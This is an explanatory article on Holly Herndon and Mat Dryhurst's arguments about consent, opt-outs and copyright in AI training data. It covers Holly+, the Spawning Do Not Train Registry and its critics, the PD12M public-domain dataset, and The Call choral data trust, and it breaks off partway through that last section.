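# Holly Herndon on consent, opt-outs and copyright in AI training

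## Herndon's argument and its origins, 2016 to 2022

Holly Herndon is an American composer and artist based in Berlin who has trained her own machine learning models since about 2016. She does most of this work with her husband, the artist Mat Dryhurst. Over the same period, both have made arguments about who should decide how training data (the images, recordings or texts from which an AI model learns) is used. Herndon believes the people behind the data should have a say. She doubts that copyright in its present form can give them one, and looks instead to shared technical standards, registries and collective ownership.

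Herndon grew up in East Tennessee, where she sang in church choirs. She earned a master's degree at Mills College in California, then a doctorate at Stanford University's computer music centre, according to Scientific American's *This musician built an AI clone of her voice*. Her Stanford thesis, *PROTO* (2019), is about music and machine learning, and how AI complicates ideas of authorship and ownership. Since 2020 she and Dryhurst have hosted *Interdependence*, a podcast where they interview artists, engineers and theorists.

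The argument starts with Herndon's 2019 album *PROTO*. She told the online publication New Suns that she wanted to see whether she could train an AI on her own recordings and those of people close to her. She founded a vocal ensemble and fed its recordings to a model she named Spawn. She also held public ceremonies where audiences sang for the model. She calls the result "consenting data". She also worked this way out of necessity and habit. She told Scientific American that she had to make her own dataset in those years, before commercial music generators existed, and that as an electronic musician she had always built her own sounds.

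### How a model learns, and what copyright covers

Spawn is a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers. Such networks learn patterns from a dataset and use them to generate new material, as SPIN (2019) explained in an article on Herndon and other musicians. In one common design for sound, the network receives a short stretch of a recording and predicts what comes next. The training program compares the prediction with the real recording and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the network can generate new sound by continuing from its own predictions. The trained network is a set of adjusted numbers rather than an archive of the recordings, although models sometimes retain passages well enough to reproduce them.

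Herndon described her procedure in *‘Artificial Intelligence?’ No, Collective Intelligence*, a 2024 episode of The Ezra Klein Show, a New York Times podcast. For the song "Swim" she used timbre transfer, in which a model learns the character of one sound and applies it to the performance of another. The software could then handle only one note at a time, so she split the choral writing into single lines, fed each line to Spawn, and got it back in the timbre of her ensemble. For "Godmother" she trained Spawn on her own singing and then gave it tracks by the producer Jlin, which are mostly percussion. Spawn produced something close to beatboxing in Herndon's voice, which she had never performed herself.

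Copyright protects original works once someone has fixed them in a lasting form, such as a page, a file or a tape. Only the owner may copy the work, adapt it, distribute it or perform it in public. Anyone may use ideas, facts and styles. A recorded song has two copyrights, one in the composition and one in the recording, as the podcast Twenty Thousand Hertz explains in an episode on sampling. Under US law, the recording copyright covers only the recorded sounds, so a singer who imitates another singer's delivery does not infringe it.

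Fair use is the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user took, and the effect on the market for the original. The doctrine has no fixed list of permitted uses, so people could disagree sharply about whether it covers AI training.

### The two camps

Rebecca Tushnet, a copyright scholar at Harvard, told *The New Yorker* that the precedents were "pretty favorable" to training and that, if the output does not infringe, copyright has no interest to protect. The Berkman Klein Center's *Holly Herndon’s Infinite Art* reproduces her comment. The argument for free training is roughly that developers copy works to extract patterns, which copyright does not protect. American courts had already accepted the copying of whole books to build a search index. If a model produces something too close to a protected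 work, the owner can sue over that output.

There is also a policy argument that does not depend on sympathy for AI companies. The novelist and digital rights campaigner Cory Doctorow has argued that a new right to control training would do most artists little good, because the handful of publishers, labels and studios that buy their work would demand the right in every contract and then sell it. Researchers, archivists and small developers, who also copy works in bulk to analyse them, would face a new barrier.

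Those who reject the fair use defence argue that companies download entire works for profit, and that copyright reserves copying to the owner. The model can then produce songs or pictures that compete with the ones it learned from, which harms the market for the originals, the harm fair use is supposed to be most careful about. They also argue that getting permission is practical, as Matthew Stratton did in the title of his essay for the 2024 Columbia Law School symposium *Past, Present and Future of Copyright Licensing*, "Market-Based Licensing for Publishers' Works Is Feasible. Big Tech Agrees." If a market in licences can exist, a company that takes a work without a licence deprives the owner of a sale and of the chance to refuse. Critics call the far end of this position copyright maximalism, the view that copyright should give owners the widest possible control, including over training.

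Herndon's best-known statement of her position comes from a 2024 interview on The Ezra Klein Show. According to an automatic transcript, she placed herself in "the sexy middle ground" between people who favour open use of everything and people who want a strict "IP lockdown". By then she had been developing this position for several years.

### From sampling to spawning

Herndon and Dryhurst use the word "spawning" for making new works from a model trained on someone's earlier work. They coined it because people kept comparing the practice to sampling, which they thought was misleading. A musician who samples takes a particular recording and changes what surrounds it. A model of a singer's voice contains no snippets of recordings, and it can produce any number of songs that the singer never sang. Herndon described the difference by saying that "if a sample is dead, a spawn is a reanimated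 corpse". In CoinDesk's *How Can Information Be Free but Expensive?* (2022), Dryhurst gave the example of David Bowie, saying that sampling a Bowie line and shifting its pitch is different from singing whatever one likes as Bowie.

In a September 2020 conversation, which Herndon, Nixdorff and Zong published as *Version Space* (2020), she concluded from this that a computer could take in the logic of a sound and make something similar "without falling under copyright". In Document Journal's *Who does your voice belong to?* (2022), she went further and said that there was no intellectual property law around training sets. That was too strong, because the EU had adopted an exception for text and data mining (automated copying for analysis) in 2019, and US copyright law applied to copies made for training as it does to any others. How it applied was still unsettled in early 2022.

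Her argument is stronger for voices, because copyright does not cover them. Herndon acknowledges that other rights protect a person's identity. Dryhurst told Art Basel in 2024 that he would get into a lot of trouble if he sold a CD under Taylor Swift's name, although the sound of the voice is not itself copyrightable. Herndon also thinks this gap in the law fits the nature of a voice, because people learn to speak and sing by mimicking those around them, which makes a voice partly common property before anyone performs with it.

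Herndon's examples from the history of sampling count against free training, though her reasoning up to this point could also support it. In *Version Space* she recalled the German group Enigma, whose worldwide hit "Return to Innocence" used a recording of the Duanas, an indigenous Taiwanese couple, singing a drinking song. Enigma had wrongly assumed that the recording was old archival material, free for anyone to use, and settled with the couple out of court. She also told Document Journal about Gregory Coleman, who played the six-second drum break that became the most sampled passage in modern music. Coleman died homeless and never received royalties.

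These cases support her worry, but they are limited evidence about copyright. The Duanas were eventually paid because they had a legal claim. Copyright also covered the recording of Coleman's drumming, but it did not get him paid. His bandleader held the rights and for decades earned nothing from the samples either. Coleman's case closely fits Doctorow's point about who ends up holding the rights.

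Herndon concludes from this history that using a sound brings a duty towards the people behind it. In her account, sampling culture treated recordings as detachable from their makers. She thinks this attitude cannot carry over to machine learning, because "inspiration" is a poor excuse once the borrowing is automated and industrial. She says people need new habits of asking, crediting and sharing, which she calls "data manners" in the Klein interview. The phrase fits, because people rely on manners where the law has no rule or is slow to provide one. It does not settle what happens to people who ignore those manners.

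### Does consent follow?

Herndon told Klein that intellectual property is a grey area in spawning because, unlike in sampling, one is not making a copy. That isn't true of the whole process. Before training starts, someone has to download the files, store them and usually convert them, and each of these steps makes a copy. Her description fits the finished model better, except for any passages it has memorised. Copyright therefore applies to training, at least in the US, where the dispute is over whether fair use excuses the copying.

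If Herndon is right that nothing protected by copyright survives into the output, that does not create a duty to ask for consent. Tushnet starts from the same supposition and concludes that the owner has no complaint under copyright. AI companies make a related argument when they compare training to a musician absorbing influences. When Klein put that comparison to Herndon, she explained how spawning differs from sampling. This does not fully answer the comparison, since a musician influenced by Bowie is not sampling him either.

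Herndon gave a better answer in 2020, when she discussed automation. A singer who loves Bowie makes a limited number of songs with her own body and accent, while a model of Bowie's voice can produce any number for anyone who asks. That seems a good moral reason to want a new rule about consent, but it does not show that existing law contains one. It also suggests that copyright fits the problem less badly than Herndon implies, because judges deciding fair use already consider the market for the original, which an endless supply of substitutes directly affects. Her case against copyright is therefore incomplete for songs and pictures, but much stronger for voices, which copyright never covered.

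Dryhurst developed the scale argument in his ArtReview essay *AI Art and the Problem of Consent*. He writes in his own voice but describes Herndon as a partner in the idea. He treats free culture and rigid IP protection as ideologies of the last century, and finds both inadequate to a machine that can make infinite works from one person's data. He traces the trouble to the design of the web. In the 1960s Ted Nelson, who conceived of hypertext, planned a publishing network called Xanadu with two-way links, so that a reader could follow any borrowed passage back to its source and a payment could follow the same route. Tim Berners-Lee's web used one-way links, and media circulated without ties to its makers. In Dryhurst's account, large AI models are a consequence of that choice. He asks for new "protocols of consent" and says he has no wish to limit experimentation or entrench old IP law.

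The proposal is partly an engineering one. Keeping the link between a work and the person it came from makes it possible to credit and pay that person. Herndon and Dryhurst had already tried this on her own voice.

### Holly+

Herndon released Holly+ in July 2021 with the music technology company Never Before Heard Sounds. Visitors to the website could upload audio, up to five minutes long according to The Quietus' *Holly Herndon Launches AI Twin, Holly+*, and receive it back in a processed version of her voice. In her launch statement, in The FADER's *Holly Herndon announces new voice instrument and “digital twin” Holly+* (2021), she assumed that vocal deepfakes would stay and wanted to find a balance between protecting artists and letting people experiment.

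She explained the design a day after the launch in The FADER's *Holly Herndon on the power of machine learning* (2021). She chose to let anyone use the voice for anything. Users owned what they made, could publish it, and owed her no royalty. The alternative was to guard her likeness through constant takedown demands, an "IP war" that only people with teams of lawyers could fight. Only works proposed as official Holly+ works went before a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group whose members hold voting tokens recorded on a blockchain.

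The first members were Herndon, Dryhurst, their management and the two engineers who had built the model. Artists with approved works could join. Herndon told Vice that friends, family and supporters would also receive tokens, but that she would not sell them publicly because voters needed to understand who she was. Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of Digital Identities* later reported that hundreds of people had a share in the governance. Herndon kept a veto but told New Suns she might never use it.

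Approval marked a work as official, so a listener who came across Holly+ "saying something strange" could check whether it was a bootleg (Dryhurst, quoted in Yalcinkaya, 2021, *Holly Herndon on vocal deep fakes and launching her digital twin Holly+*). It also let the DAO auction the work as a non-fungible token, a blockchain record of ownership.

Accounts of the income split differ. Dryhurst told Art Basel in 2024 that the protocol shared profits "50-50 back to Holly", and that it did so for any media made with her voice. The project's own Holly+ auction page sets out something narrower. It applies only to works the DAO sells, and it divides the profit three ways:

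- 50% to the artist who made the work
- 40% to the DAO's treasury, to pay for new tools
- 10% to Herndon for the use of her likeness

A profit of $1,000 would therefore bring the artist $500, the treasury $400 and Herndon $100. If the buyer later resold the work for $2,000, a 10% royalty of $200 would be split the same way, into $100, $80 and $20. Calling this an even split is fair only if the treasury counts as Herndon's side, but the members were supposed to vote on how to spend its money.

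Dryhurst calls this approach "permissive IP", a term he credits to their friend Jay Springett. Anyone may use the material, but the person it came from keeps the power to endorse some uses and share in the money from them. Herndon prefers "identity play", a pun on the same initials. The approach depends on a bet she described to CoinDesk, that something can become more valuable as it spreads, so an artist gains by letting copies circulate and selling the official ones.

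Holly+ was an encouraging but small test of that bet. Herndon said in the Klein interview that people did use the voice and that sales made a modest profit, enough to keep building tools. The conditions were also favorable. She told The FADER that she found it easier to open up the first version because it still sounded scratchy and artificial, and that a more lifelike model would raise a whole new set of questions. Approval also doesn't restrain people who don't care about it. In 2020, discussing a bot trained on the rapper Travis Scott's music without his consent, she had insisted that the context of a sound still matters. After releasing Holly+, she told Zora, the company whose platform hosted the auctions, that she had "zero control over the context" and found this exciting. The remarks are compatible, since she had volunteered and Scott had not, but few artists are likely to share her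 enthusiasm for giving up that control.

In 2023 the singer Grimes invited fans to use an AI version of her voice in return for half the royalties. Within a day, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2023), she was asking them not to make "Nazi anthems" and threatening takedowns of songs with toxic lyrics. Herndon's scheme allows such songs to be left unapproved, but Holly+ could not show whether that would satisfy a star whose voice millions of people recognise.

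Herndon chose to be the subject of Holly+, and she and her partners controlled the model. Most people whose work ends up in training data never get to choose. In August 2022 she and Dryhurst published an episode of *Interdependence* with Emad Mostaque, whose company was about to release the image generator Stable Diffusion. Its training data came from the open web, and nobody had asked the artists. By the autumn the couple had co-founded a company, Spawning, and launched Have I Been Trained, an online tool that let artists search for their own work in such data.

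## The opt-out registry and its critics, 2022 to 2024

Herndon and Dryhurst launched Spawning in September 2022 with Jordan Meyer and Patrick Hoepner, the founders of a software studio called WolfBear. They wanted artists to be able to decide whether AI developers could train on their work, as Input's *This couple is launching an organization to protect artists* reported at the time. An artist would record a preference once, free of charge, and Spawning would pass it on to every developer willing to respect it. The planned standard, Source+, covered permissions as well as refusals, and musicians and writers as well as visual artists. (Spawning later used almost the same name, Source.Plus, for a data platform.)

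Dryhurst told Input that the founders were not looking to build tools for "DMCA takedowns and copyright hell", and that he did not think such tools would work. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law of 1998, a copyright owner who finds an unauthorised copy on a website can send a notice to the company hosting it, which has to remove the copy promptly or risk losing its legal immunity. The owner has to repeat this for every copy. Deleting a picture from a website also does not change a model that has already been trained on it.

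Dryhurst was worried about living, mid-career artists with a distinctive style, not about people generating a McDonald's in the style of Rembrandt, who is dead and canonised. A registry could only partly help these artists. It could keep particular pictures out of training, but a model can still pick up a style from unregistered copies or from other people's imitations. Users can also fine-tune a released model (train it further on a small set of examples) with pictures they have gathered themselves. The Decoder's *Artists remove 80 million images from Stable Diffusion 3 training data* raised the fine-tuning problem in 2023.

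He also predicted that more artists would "ultimately opt in than out", once they and the developers had some respect for each other. The early numbers don't show whether he was right, because Spawning had only just launched a verified opt-in when it announced its first opt-out total in March 2023.

### How the registry works

LAION-5B, the dataset behind the first versions of Stable Diffusion, contains no pictures. It is a table of about 5.8 billion rows. Each row has the web address of an image, a caption and a few scores, such as the estimated probability that the image carries a watermark. LAION, the nonprofit that compiled it, extracted the addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. To train a model, a developer runs a program that goes down the list and downloads each image from the server where it sits. Spawning's *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping*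 describes this process and where the registry fits into it:

1. An artist searches LAION-5B on Have I Been Trained, which loads the pictures behind the addresses so that people can see them.
2. The artist selects the pictures that are theirs, and Spawning adds those addresses to its Do Not Train Registry.
3. When a developer starts downloading images, the developer's software checks the addresses against the registry in large batches.
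4. The software skips every registered address, so the model never trains on the file there.

Suppose an illustrator's picture appears on her portfolio site, the commissioning magazine's site and a fan's blog. LAION-5B may then have three rows for it. If she registers only the portfolio copy, the software skips that row but downloads the other two, and the model still learns from her picture. Registering her whole domain would not help, because that covers only the files on her own site. She could add the other two addresses through Have I Been Trained or Spawning's browser extension, but she would have to find them first. Spawning acknowledged that nobody had an effective way to register a picture itself, wherever it appears.

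The table also has no column for the page where an image appeared, or for its owner or licence. Dryhurst had blamed the web's one-way links for the loss of this information. The registry added back one piece of it, the owner's refusal, but only for addresses that someone had registered.

### Robots.txt, ai.txt and Kudurru

Website owners could already tell crawlers (programs that follow links from page to page and save what they find) to stay out by listing them in a small text file called robots.txt. *LAION-5B* (2022), the paper that introduced LAION's dataset, reasoned that because the crawling followed robots.txt, "users consent to their sites being crawled", though it conceded that people in the photographs might never have agreed to the upload. Anyone who objected could delete the image from the underlying website or ask LAION to remove the link.

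Spawning thought robots.txt was insufficient. Artists' work often sits on sites they do not run, where they cannot edit the file. A crawler reads robots.txt when it collects web pages, but the program that later downloads the images goes straight to the image servers and usually does not read the file. Spawning's *Reflections on the Hamburg Court's Ruling on LAION* puts the gap between the two steps at months or even years, and if an owner changes her robots.txt in that time, the download is not affected. If another site links to her image, the crawler may pick up the address there, under that site's permissions instead of hers. An owner who still wants to appear in search results also has to name each unwanted AI crawler separately and keep adding new ones.

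Spawning therefore proposed ai.txt, a similar file that a developer's software would read just before each download. An owner can set different rules for images, text and other media, and the rules apply even when the developer found the file's address on someone else's page. Spawning's *One Size Does Not Fit All* also lists the limits of the company's tools. Ai.txt works only on a site the owner controls, and Have I Been Trained finds only images already in LAION-5B. Opt-outs embedded in an image file can travel with it, but X and Pinterest remove them on upload. Spawning compared the methods to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, because each has gaps but enough of them together cover most cases.

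Kudurru, another Spawning tool, gives artists some defence against developers who ignore opt-out requests. When a participating server detects a program scraping its images, it can refuse to send the file or send a different one. This works because LAION-5B lists the addresses of images, and the content at an address can change. An address listed as a cactus might return a platypus. The defence works only on participating servers, and only if they recognise the scraper.

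### The agreement with Stability AI

In December 2022 Stability AI agreed to honour Spawning's opt-outs when it trained Stable Diffusion 3. Dryhurst said artists had "around a couple of weeks" to opt out, according to MIT Technology Review's *Artists can now opt out of the next version of Stable Diffusion* (2022). The eventual deadline was 3 March 2023. Emad Mostaque, then Stability's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that he saw "no legal reason" for honouring the opt-outs and was curious how the model's output would differ, as VentureBeat's *Stability AI to honor artist opt-out requests for Stable Diffusion 3* reported.

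After the deadline, Spawning announced that artists had withdrawn 78 million works, according to HOLO's *78 Million Artworks Removed from AI Training, Artist-Activist Group Says*. Other outlets reported 80 million. Open Future's *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (2023) reports that a little over 40,000 opt-outs, about one in 2,000, came through Have I Been Trained, where people searched for their own pictures, and more than 79 million came through platforms such as ArtStation and large rightsholders such as the stock photo company Shutterstock.

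The Decoder added that artists on the partner platforms either chose to opt out or had their images excluded by default. The headline total is thus weak evidence of what artists wanted, but better evidence of how much defaults matter, since a handful of companies excluded nearly two thousand times as many images as all the individual users of the search tool. That comparison is a little unfair because Spawning reviewed each claim by hand, and its feature for removing many images by one artist was not ready in time.

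The 80 million opt-outs amounted to about 1.4% of LAION-5B's 5.8 billion entries. Stable Diffusion used a subset of about two billion images, so the share could have reached 4% if every opt-out fell inside that subset. According to Document Journal, Herndon and Dryhurst expected in April 2023 that the total would double within a year, and it doubled in only a few months. In *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2023), Stability's July testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Ben Brooks promised that the company would honour more than 160 million opt-out requests in upcoming training. He also maintained that fair use protected training. In *Response to questions from Senator Tillis for Mr. Ben Brooks* (2023), he repeated the fair use argument when the senator asked whether Stability had sought licences.

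Some evidence suggests that Stability kept its promise, but it comes from Spawning, which worked with Stability on removing the images. When Stability released an interim model, Stable Diffusion XL 1.0, in July 2023, it said it had not yet removed all the flagged artwork from its training data. In early 2024 Spawning's *In the EU, Opt-outs Are the Way Forward* announced that Stable Diffusion 3 and another model, Stable Cascade, had both been trained without the registered images. Spawning was in a position to know, but it was also celebrating its own success.

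Outsiders had little information to check. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) points out that Stability described the training data for a later model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, only as "a wide variety of data", including synthetic data and filtered public data. This secrecy is a problem for the opt-out approach because artists can't search a dataset that its developer keeps private. Have I Been Trained could show artists their pictures only because LAION had published its list.

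### The case against opt-outs

Karla Ortiz, an artist and board member of the Concept Art Association, objected as soon as Stability announced the agreement. She told MIT Technology Review that under an opt-out "every single artist in the world is automatically opted in". The composer Ed Newton-Rex later argued at length against opt-outs. He had led Stability's audio team until November 2023, when he resigned over the company's view that training is fair use. The Irish Times reported that by October 2024 more than 20,000 people, including Thom Yorke and Kazuo Ishiguro, had signed his statement against unlicensed training.

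Newton-Rex (2024), in *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs*, argues that most people who would object never learn that they can. When the music library AudioSparx let its members opt out of a training deal with Stability, 10% did. Yet in a poll of 4,274 songwriters, composers and publishers in Australia and New Zealand, 95% said that developers must ask permission first. These figures are less contradictory than he suggests, because they come from different groups and a songwriter who insists on being asked might still accept a particular offer. But his objection still holds, because a developer using an opt-out cannot tell a willing artist from one who has never heard of the scheme.

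Herndon largely agrees. She told The Ezra Klein Show in 2024 that ideally developers would have asked permission from the start, "but that's not how things played out". She wants developers to accept opt-outs as a standard first, so that an opt-in economy can grow. Her reply explains why the first image generators were trained without consent, but not why the next one should be, since Stability was about to train a new model and could have asked.

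A better defence is that Spawning could not force developers to cooperate. No American court had decided whether training required permission, and a developer might grant a request that removed a few percent of its images. Dryhurst told MIT Technology Review he hoped the service would supplement legislation or make up for its absence. The danger is that a temporary measure becomes permanent. Barbara Rasin, a law student writing in 2025, called opt-out schemes an "empty promise" that lets companies keep using unlicensed work while appearing to comply with the law.

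The work of opting out also falls on artists. Newton-Rex listed the places where he had published his music and writing, from MySpace and Bebo to sheet-music sites, newspapers and academic journals. He would have to deal with all of them, then with everyone who had licensed his work, and then do it again for each new piece. Rasin compared this with music licensing, where a musician must get a licence before reworking another songwriter's melody. Under an opt-out rule, the songwriter would have to find each new version.

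Spawning saw this problem too, and presented its registry as the remedy. Google and Meta had begun to set up their own opt-out procedures, and Spawning argued that artists could not be expected to follow a different one for every company. This is a good argument for a single shared registry, but it supports an opt-in registry equally well.

Newton-Rex overstates his case when he writes that opt-outs work only on web domains the owner controls, because Spawning's extension can register a copy on someone else's site. He is right that the owner still has to find the copies. By his account, software that recognises copies automatically would still miss a screenshot of a text, a bootleg of a concert, or a song inside a new recording. The UK government later shelved a proposed opt-out rule after a consultation raised similar concerns about the burden on creators, according to the law firm Pinsent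 Masons.

Opting out does not affect models that have already been trained. A developer cannot simply delete a picture from a trained model, and the only reliable way to remove its influence is to train the model again without it. Stability had also released Stable Diffusion for anyone to download and could not recall those copies. Newton-Rex adds that developers train new models on synthetic data, the output of older models, so a work can keep influencing models after its owner opts out. In its description of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, Stability states that it used synthetic data but does not name the models that produced it.

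Spawning answers that an owner can update a preference at any time and developers can check it before each new round of training. This becomes more useful as new models replace old ones, but it offers no remedy for past training. Ortiz wanted Stability to destroy its database and every model trained on artists' data. In January 2023 she and two other artists sued the company.

### What Herndon and Dryhurst said about lawsuits

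Herndon's comments on litigation in this period concern voices. In an April 2023 Twitter thread reported by Document Journal, she cited two cases that singers had won against advertisers. Ford had hired one of Bette Midler's backing singers to imitate her after Midler turned down a commercial, and Frito-Lay had imitated Tom Waits to sell Doritos. Document Journal describes Midler's case as a copyright suit, but the court relied on California law protecting a person's identity. Herndon cited the cases to show that artists already have some protection against impersonation, so she evidently did not object to every lawsuit, despite her dislike of an "IP war". Document Journal makes its own comparison between the couple's demand for control over their likeness and the claims of visual artists suing AI companies.

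In May 2023 Herndon and Dryhurst invited Andres Guadamuz, a researcher in AI and intellectual property, onto *Interdependence* to discuss the "particularities and uncertainties" of the law on AI training. An October 2022 episode had presented Spawning's launch as part of a debate about whether AI was good or bad for art.

Herndon warned artists not to sign agreements with AI clauses, and said she had turned down a record contract that required the label's approval for the use of her voice. Dryhurst pointed out that someone who signed away all uses of a recording in 1999 could not have foreseen voice models. A registry has the same problem, because a company that acquired the rights to a work may be the one deciding whether to opt it in or out.

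### Voluntary compliance

Dryhurst admitted to VentureBeat that Spawning could not fully enforce its registry, because "technically anyone could scrape the web". He expected most people to use a few models from large organisations, and he saw no reason for those organisations to refuse requests that Spawning had already compiled for them. By early 2024 Spawning had Stability AI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, as partners, and it predicted that other large developers would follow. Its complaint about the separate procedures at Google and Meta suggests that some of the most important companies were already not cooperating as Dryhurst had hoped.

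Klein raised a broader version of this doubt when he called it idealistic of Herndon to say it was not "tenable" for people to have no say in how they appear in AI systems. He said he had once thought the same about online surveillance and data collection, but people had put up with both. Meta had also trained AI on pirated books, probably including his own, and he wanted to be included and paid, which a simple refusal cannot express.

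Herndon answered that Spawning's opt-out standard was gaining traction and had a precedent in the EU's AI Act. She said further progress would take "a little bit of legislation" and some diplomacy, and she saw no reason to give up. She expected that people would eventually opt in on terms they were comfortable with.

This is a reasonable answer to Klein's pessimism, but it depends on lawmakers more than the founders' original pitch did. Open Future had noted in March 2023 that EU copyright law supported such opt-outs by letting owners reserve their works from text and data mining. The registry's best chance of binding an unwilling developer came from copyright, even though Dryhurst did not want to build tools for copyright enforcement.

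Someone also has to keep the registry running. A catalogue entry for the *Spawning Do Not Train Registry*, as it stood in April 2026, describes the public site as under maintenance and the system as apparently "in a transitional state". The latest update it lists is from September 2025, when Spawning added a feature called Face Reveal to Have I Been Trained. The entry does not establish whether developers could still check addresses against the registry during the maintenance.

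## From opting out to shared and public-domain data, 2024 to 2026

Herndon hoped that an opt-in economy would follow the opt-out registry. As she described it on The Ezra Klein Show in May 2024, developers would train their base models (the large general models that other people adapt) on public-domain data. Artists could then offer their own work for fine-tuning and charge for it. In an Art Basel interview that October, she added that groups as well as individuals could own the fine-tuning datasets.

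She did not spell out the economic reason for putting the opt-out standard first, which is that an artist can charge for permission only if a developer without permission has to leave the work alone. Spawning didn't wait for the standard. Nick Padgett, its chief technology officer, says in Spawning's *A Fireside Chat with the Creators of Public Diffusion* that the company had the idea of a public-domain model from the start, but first had to build the tools for consent and for assembling a dataset.

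### An illustrator's model

Suppose an illustrator has 600 drawings and wants to sell access to a model that draws as she does. Under Spawning's plan, this would take four steps:

1. Spawning trains the base model on pictures whose copyright has expired, or whose makers gave it up under Creative Commons Zero (CC0), a "no rights reserved" licence. It needs nobody's permission, provided that the labels are correct.
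2. The illustrator uploads her drawings to a private collection on Source.Plus, Spawning's data platform. She can permit this for drawings she owns. If a publisher bought the copyright in 100 of them, she has to ask the publisher or leave them out.
3. She fine-tunes the base model on the collection.
4. She sets a price, and other people subscribe to the result, which Spawning calls a "style plug-in".

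Jordan Meyer, Spawning's chief executive, said artists would get "the bulk" of the subscription fees but did not give a percentage. If the illustrator kept 70% and 200 people each paid $5 a month, she would earn $700 a month. The makers of the public-domain pictures would earn nothing. Meyer also imagined a group of anime artists pooling their work. They would have to agree on how to divide the money.

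The plan's third step has a gap. Spawning intended to let anyone download the base model, so a stranger could copy the illustrator's drawings from her website and fine-tune the same model without involving her. Training the base model on public-domain data doesn't prevent this, so she would need copyright or a registry that the stranger chose to respect. The part of the plan that pays artists therefore depends on the kind of enforceable right that Herndon hoped to rely on less.

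### Source.Plus and PD12M

At the end of October 2024, Spawning released Public Domain 12M (PD12M), a dataset of 12.4 million captioned images for its base model. Meyer, Padgett and colleagues (2024) write in *Public Domain 12M* that they started with about 38 million images: 23.1 million from galleries, libraries, archives and museums, 11.3 million from Wikimedia Commons, and 3.2 million from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife photographs. They took only images that the source had marked as public domain or CC0. They waited two weeks before downloading from the two volunteer-run sites, so that moderators had time to catch bad uploads.

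They then compared the addresses with the roughly two billion covered by the Do Not Train Registry and found no opt-outs. Hugging Face had run the same check on an older set of web images, Conceptual Captions 3M, and found that owners had opted out 25.4% of the addresses. The result for PD12M is welcome but not surprising, since a museum that gives a picture away has little reason to opt it out.

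Next, the team filtered out very small images, duplicates and offensive material. It then used a model trained on human ratings to score the remaining images for visual appeal, and dropped the lower-scoring half. Staff also checked samples by hand, especially for possible copyright errors.

LAION-5B lists only the web addresses of its images, but PD12M comes with stored copies, so nobody can swap the image behind a link. Anyone can search the collection on Source.Plus and flag a picture for any reason. The site hides the picture immediately, and after a review Spawning either restores it or replaces it with a similar one from about 25 million spare images. Open Future's *PD12M* praised the platform for "an exemplary level of transparency" about where the images came from.

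People downloaded the dataset more than four thousand times in its first week, according to Spawning's *It takes a village to raise a dataset*. In Adobe Design's *Rethinking creativity in the digital era*, Herndon says that developers use it to train models, but she does not name any. The download count is a sign of interest but doesn't measure use, because many people who download a dataset never train anything on it.

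### Can anyone be sure the pictures are free?

Meyer and colleagues say they "cannot guarantee with absolute certainty" the status of any single image. They relied on labels from museums and volunteers, and manually checked a little over 0.1% of the dataset. They advise organisations that build on PD12M to verify the rights themselves. A large company can afford those checks, but a small studio probably can't, and small studios were among the users Spawning most wanted to help.

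Spawning's answer is to start from trusted sources and correct mistakes quickly. This is a sensible way to maintain a dataset, but it does not help once someone has trained a model on a wrongly labelled picture. Opt-outs have the same problem with models that have already been trained.

The captions are another weak point. Spawning generated them with Florence-2, a model whose developers had trained it on copyrighted material and disclosed little about it. Florence-2 might have described an old painting by naming a living artist with a similar style, and a model trained on that caption could then have imitated the living artist on request. Spawning removed the names of artists who were still alive after 1954. It wanted to replace all the captions, but knew of no captioning model trained only on public-domain work. The pictures are in the public domain, as far as anyone can check, but making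 the dataset still relied on a model trained on copyrighted material.

### Public Diffusion

Spawning trained its image generator, Public Diffusion, on this material, which is much less data than its rivals use. PD12M is about 0.2% of the size of LAION-5B. Its pictures are also disproportionately old and Western, because those are the pictures museums have digitised. Meyer found about ten corgis in the data and concluded that the model had no chance of handling a request for one.

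Some evidence suggests that a smaller, openly licensed dataset need not produce worse pictures. In *CommonCanvas*, Gokaslan and colleagues (2024) trained image generators on about 70 million Creative Commons images, and people rated the largest model as comparable to Stable Diffusion 2. But the dataset was more than five times the size of PD12M, and Stable Diffusion 2 was already two years old. Many of the images also carried licences that require credit. Spawning avoided such licences because nobody knew how a model's output could satisfy them. Meyer liked CommonCanvas but found its photographs washed out and its paintings short of detail, and he thought his own half-trained model already did better on both.

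Spawning's main answer is that the base model doesn't need to know everything. Meyer cited research suggesting that about 600 images are enough to teach a model a concept it has never seen. Padgett argued that the lack of modern styles is an advantage, because an artist's fine-tuned version won't borrow from other living artists. This is convincing for the illustrator, who wants a model of her own work. Someone who wants a picture of a corgi in a neon-lit city will probably use another product. The plan needs subscribers as well as artists, so losing those users could also reduce the artists' income.

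These claims are hard to test because Spawning does not appear to have released the model. During a private beta that began around the end of 2024, Meyer said he aimed to publish an open-weight version, which anyone could download and adapt, "next year". In the Adobe interview, Herndon said only that Spawning was "looking into" creating a model from public-domain images. The interview is undated, but it is probably from late 2025 or 2026, because she speaks in the past tense about Starmirror, an exhibition that opened in Berlin on 31 October 2025. By June 2026 a museum in Düsseldorf was showing work made with Public Diffusion, and Artdaily's *Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst transform K21 gallery* (2026) described the model as a "proof of concept". The market in style plug-ins is still a proposal.

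### The Call

Most of the people who made PD12M's older pictures are dead and cannot take part in decisions about them. Herndon and Dryhurst worked with living contributors for *The Call*, an exhibition at London's Serpentine North Gallery from October 2024 to February 2025. They wrote a songbook to train a model, with songs that together contain all the speech sounds of English. Then they travelled around the UK to record 15 community choirs. At each session, eight soloists with their own microphones stood in a ring, surrounded by the rest of the choir. Serpentine Arts Technologies' *Dataset Card for UK Choral AI Dataset* reports 483 recordings. The artists trained the choral models with IRCAM, a French music research institute, and engineers from Stability AI.

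Herndon told Klein before the exhibition that singing suited an experiment in data governance because it is less sensitive than health records, for example. She wanted to find out how much people wanted to manage their data day to day. The project set up a data trust, a body that manages data for the people who contributed it, although Serpentine put "trust" in quotation marks in the title of its *Choral Data 'Trust' Experiment White Paper* (2025). In practice, a team of curators and lawyers acted as an intermediary between the singers and anyone who wanted the recordings. An independent data steward, Jennifer Ding, explained the training process to the singers over Zoom and collected their views.

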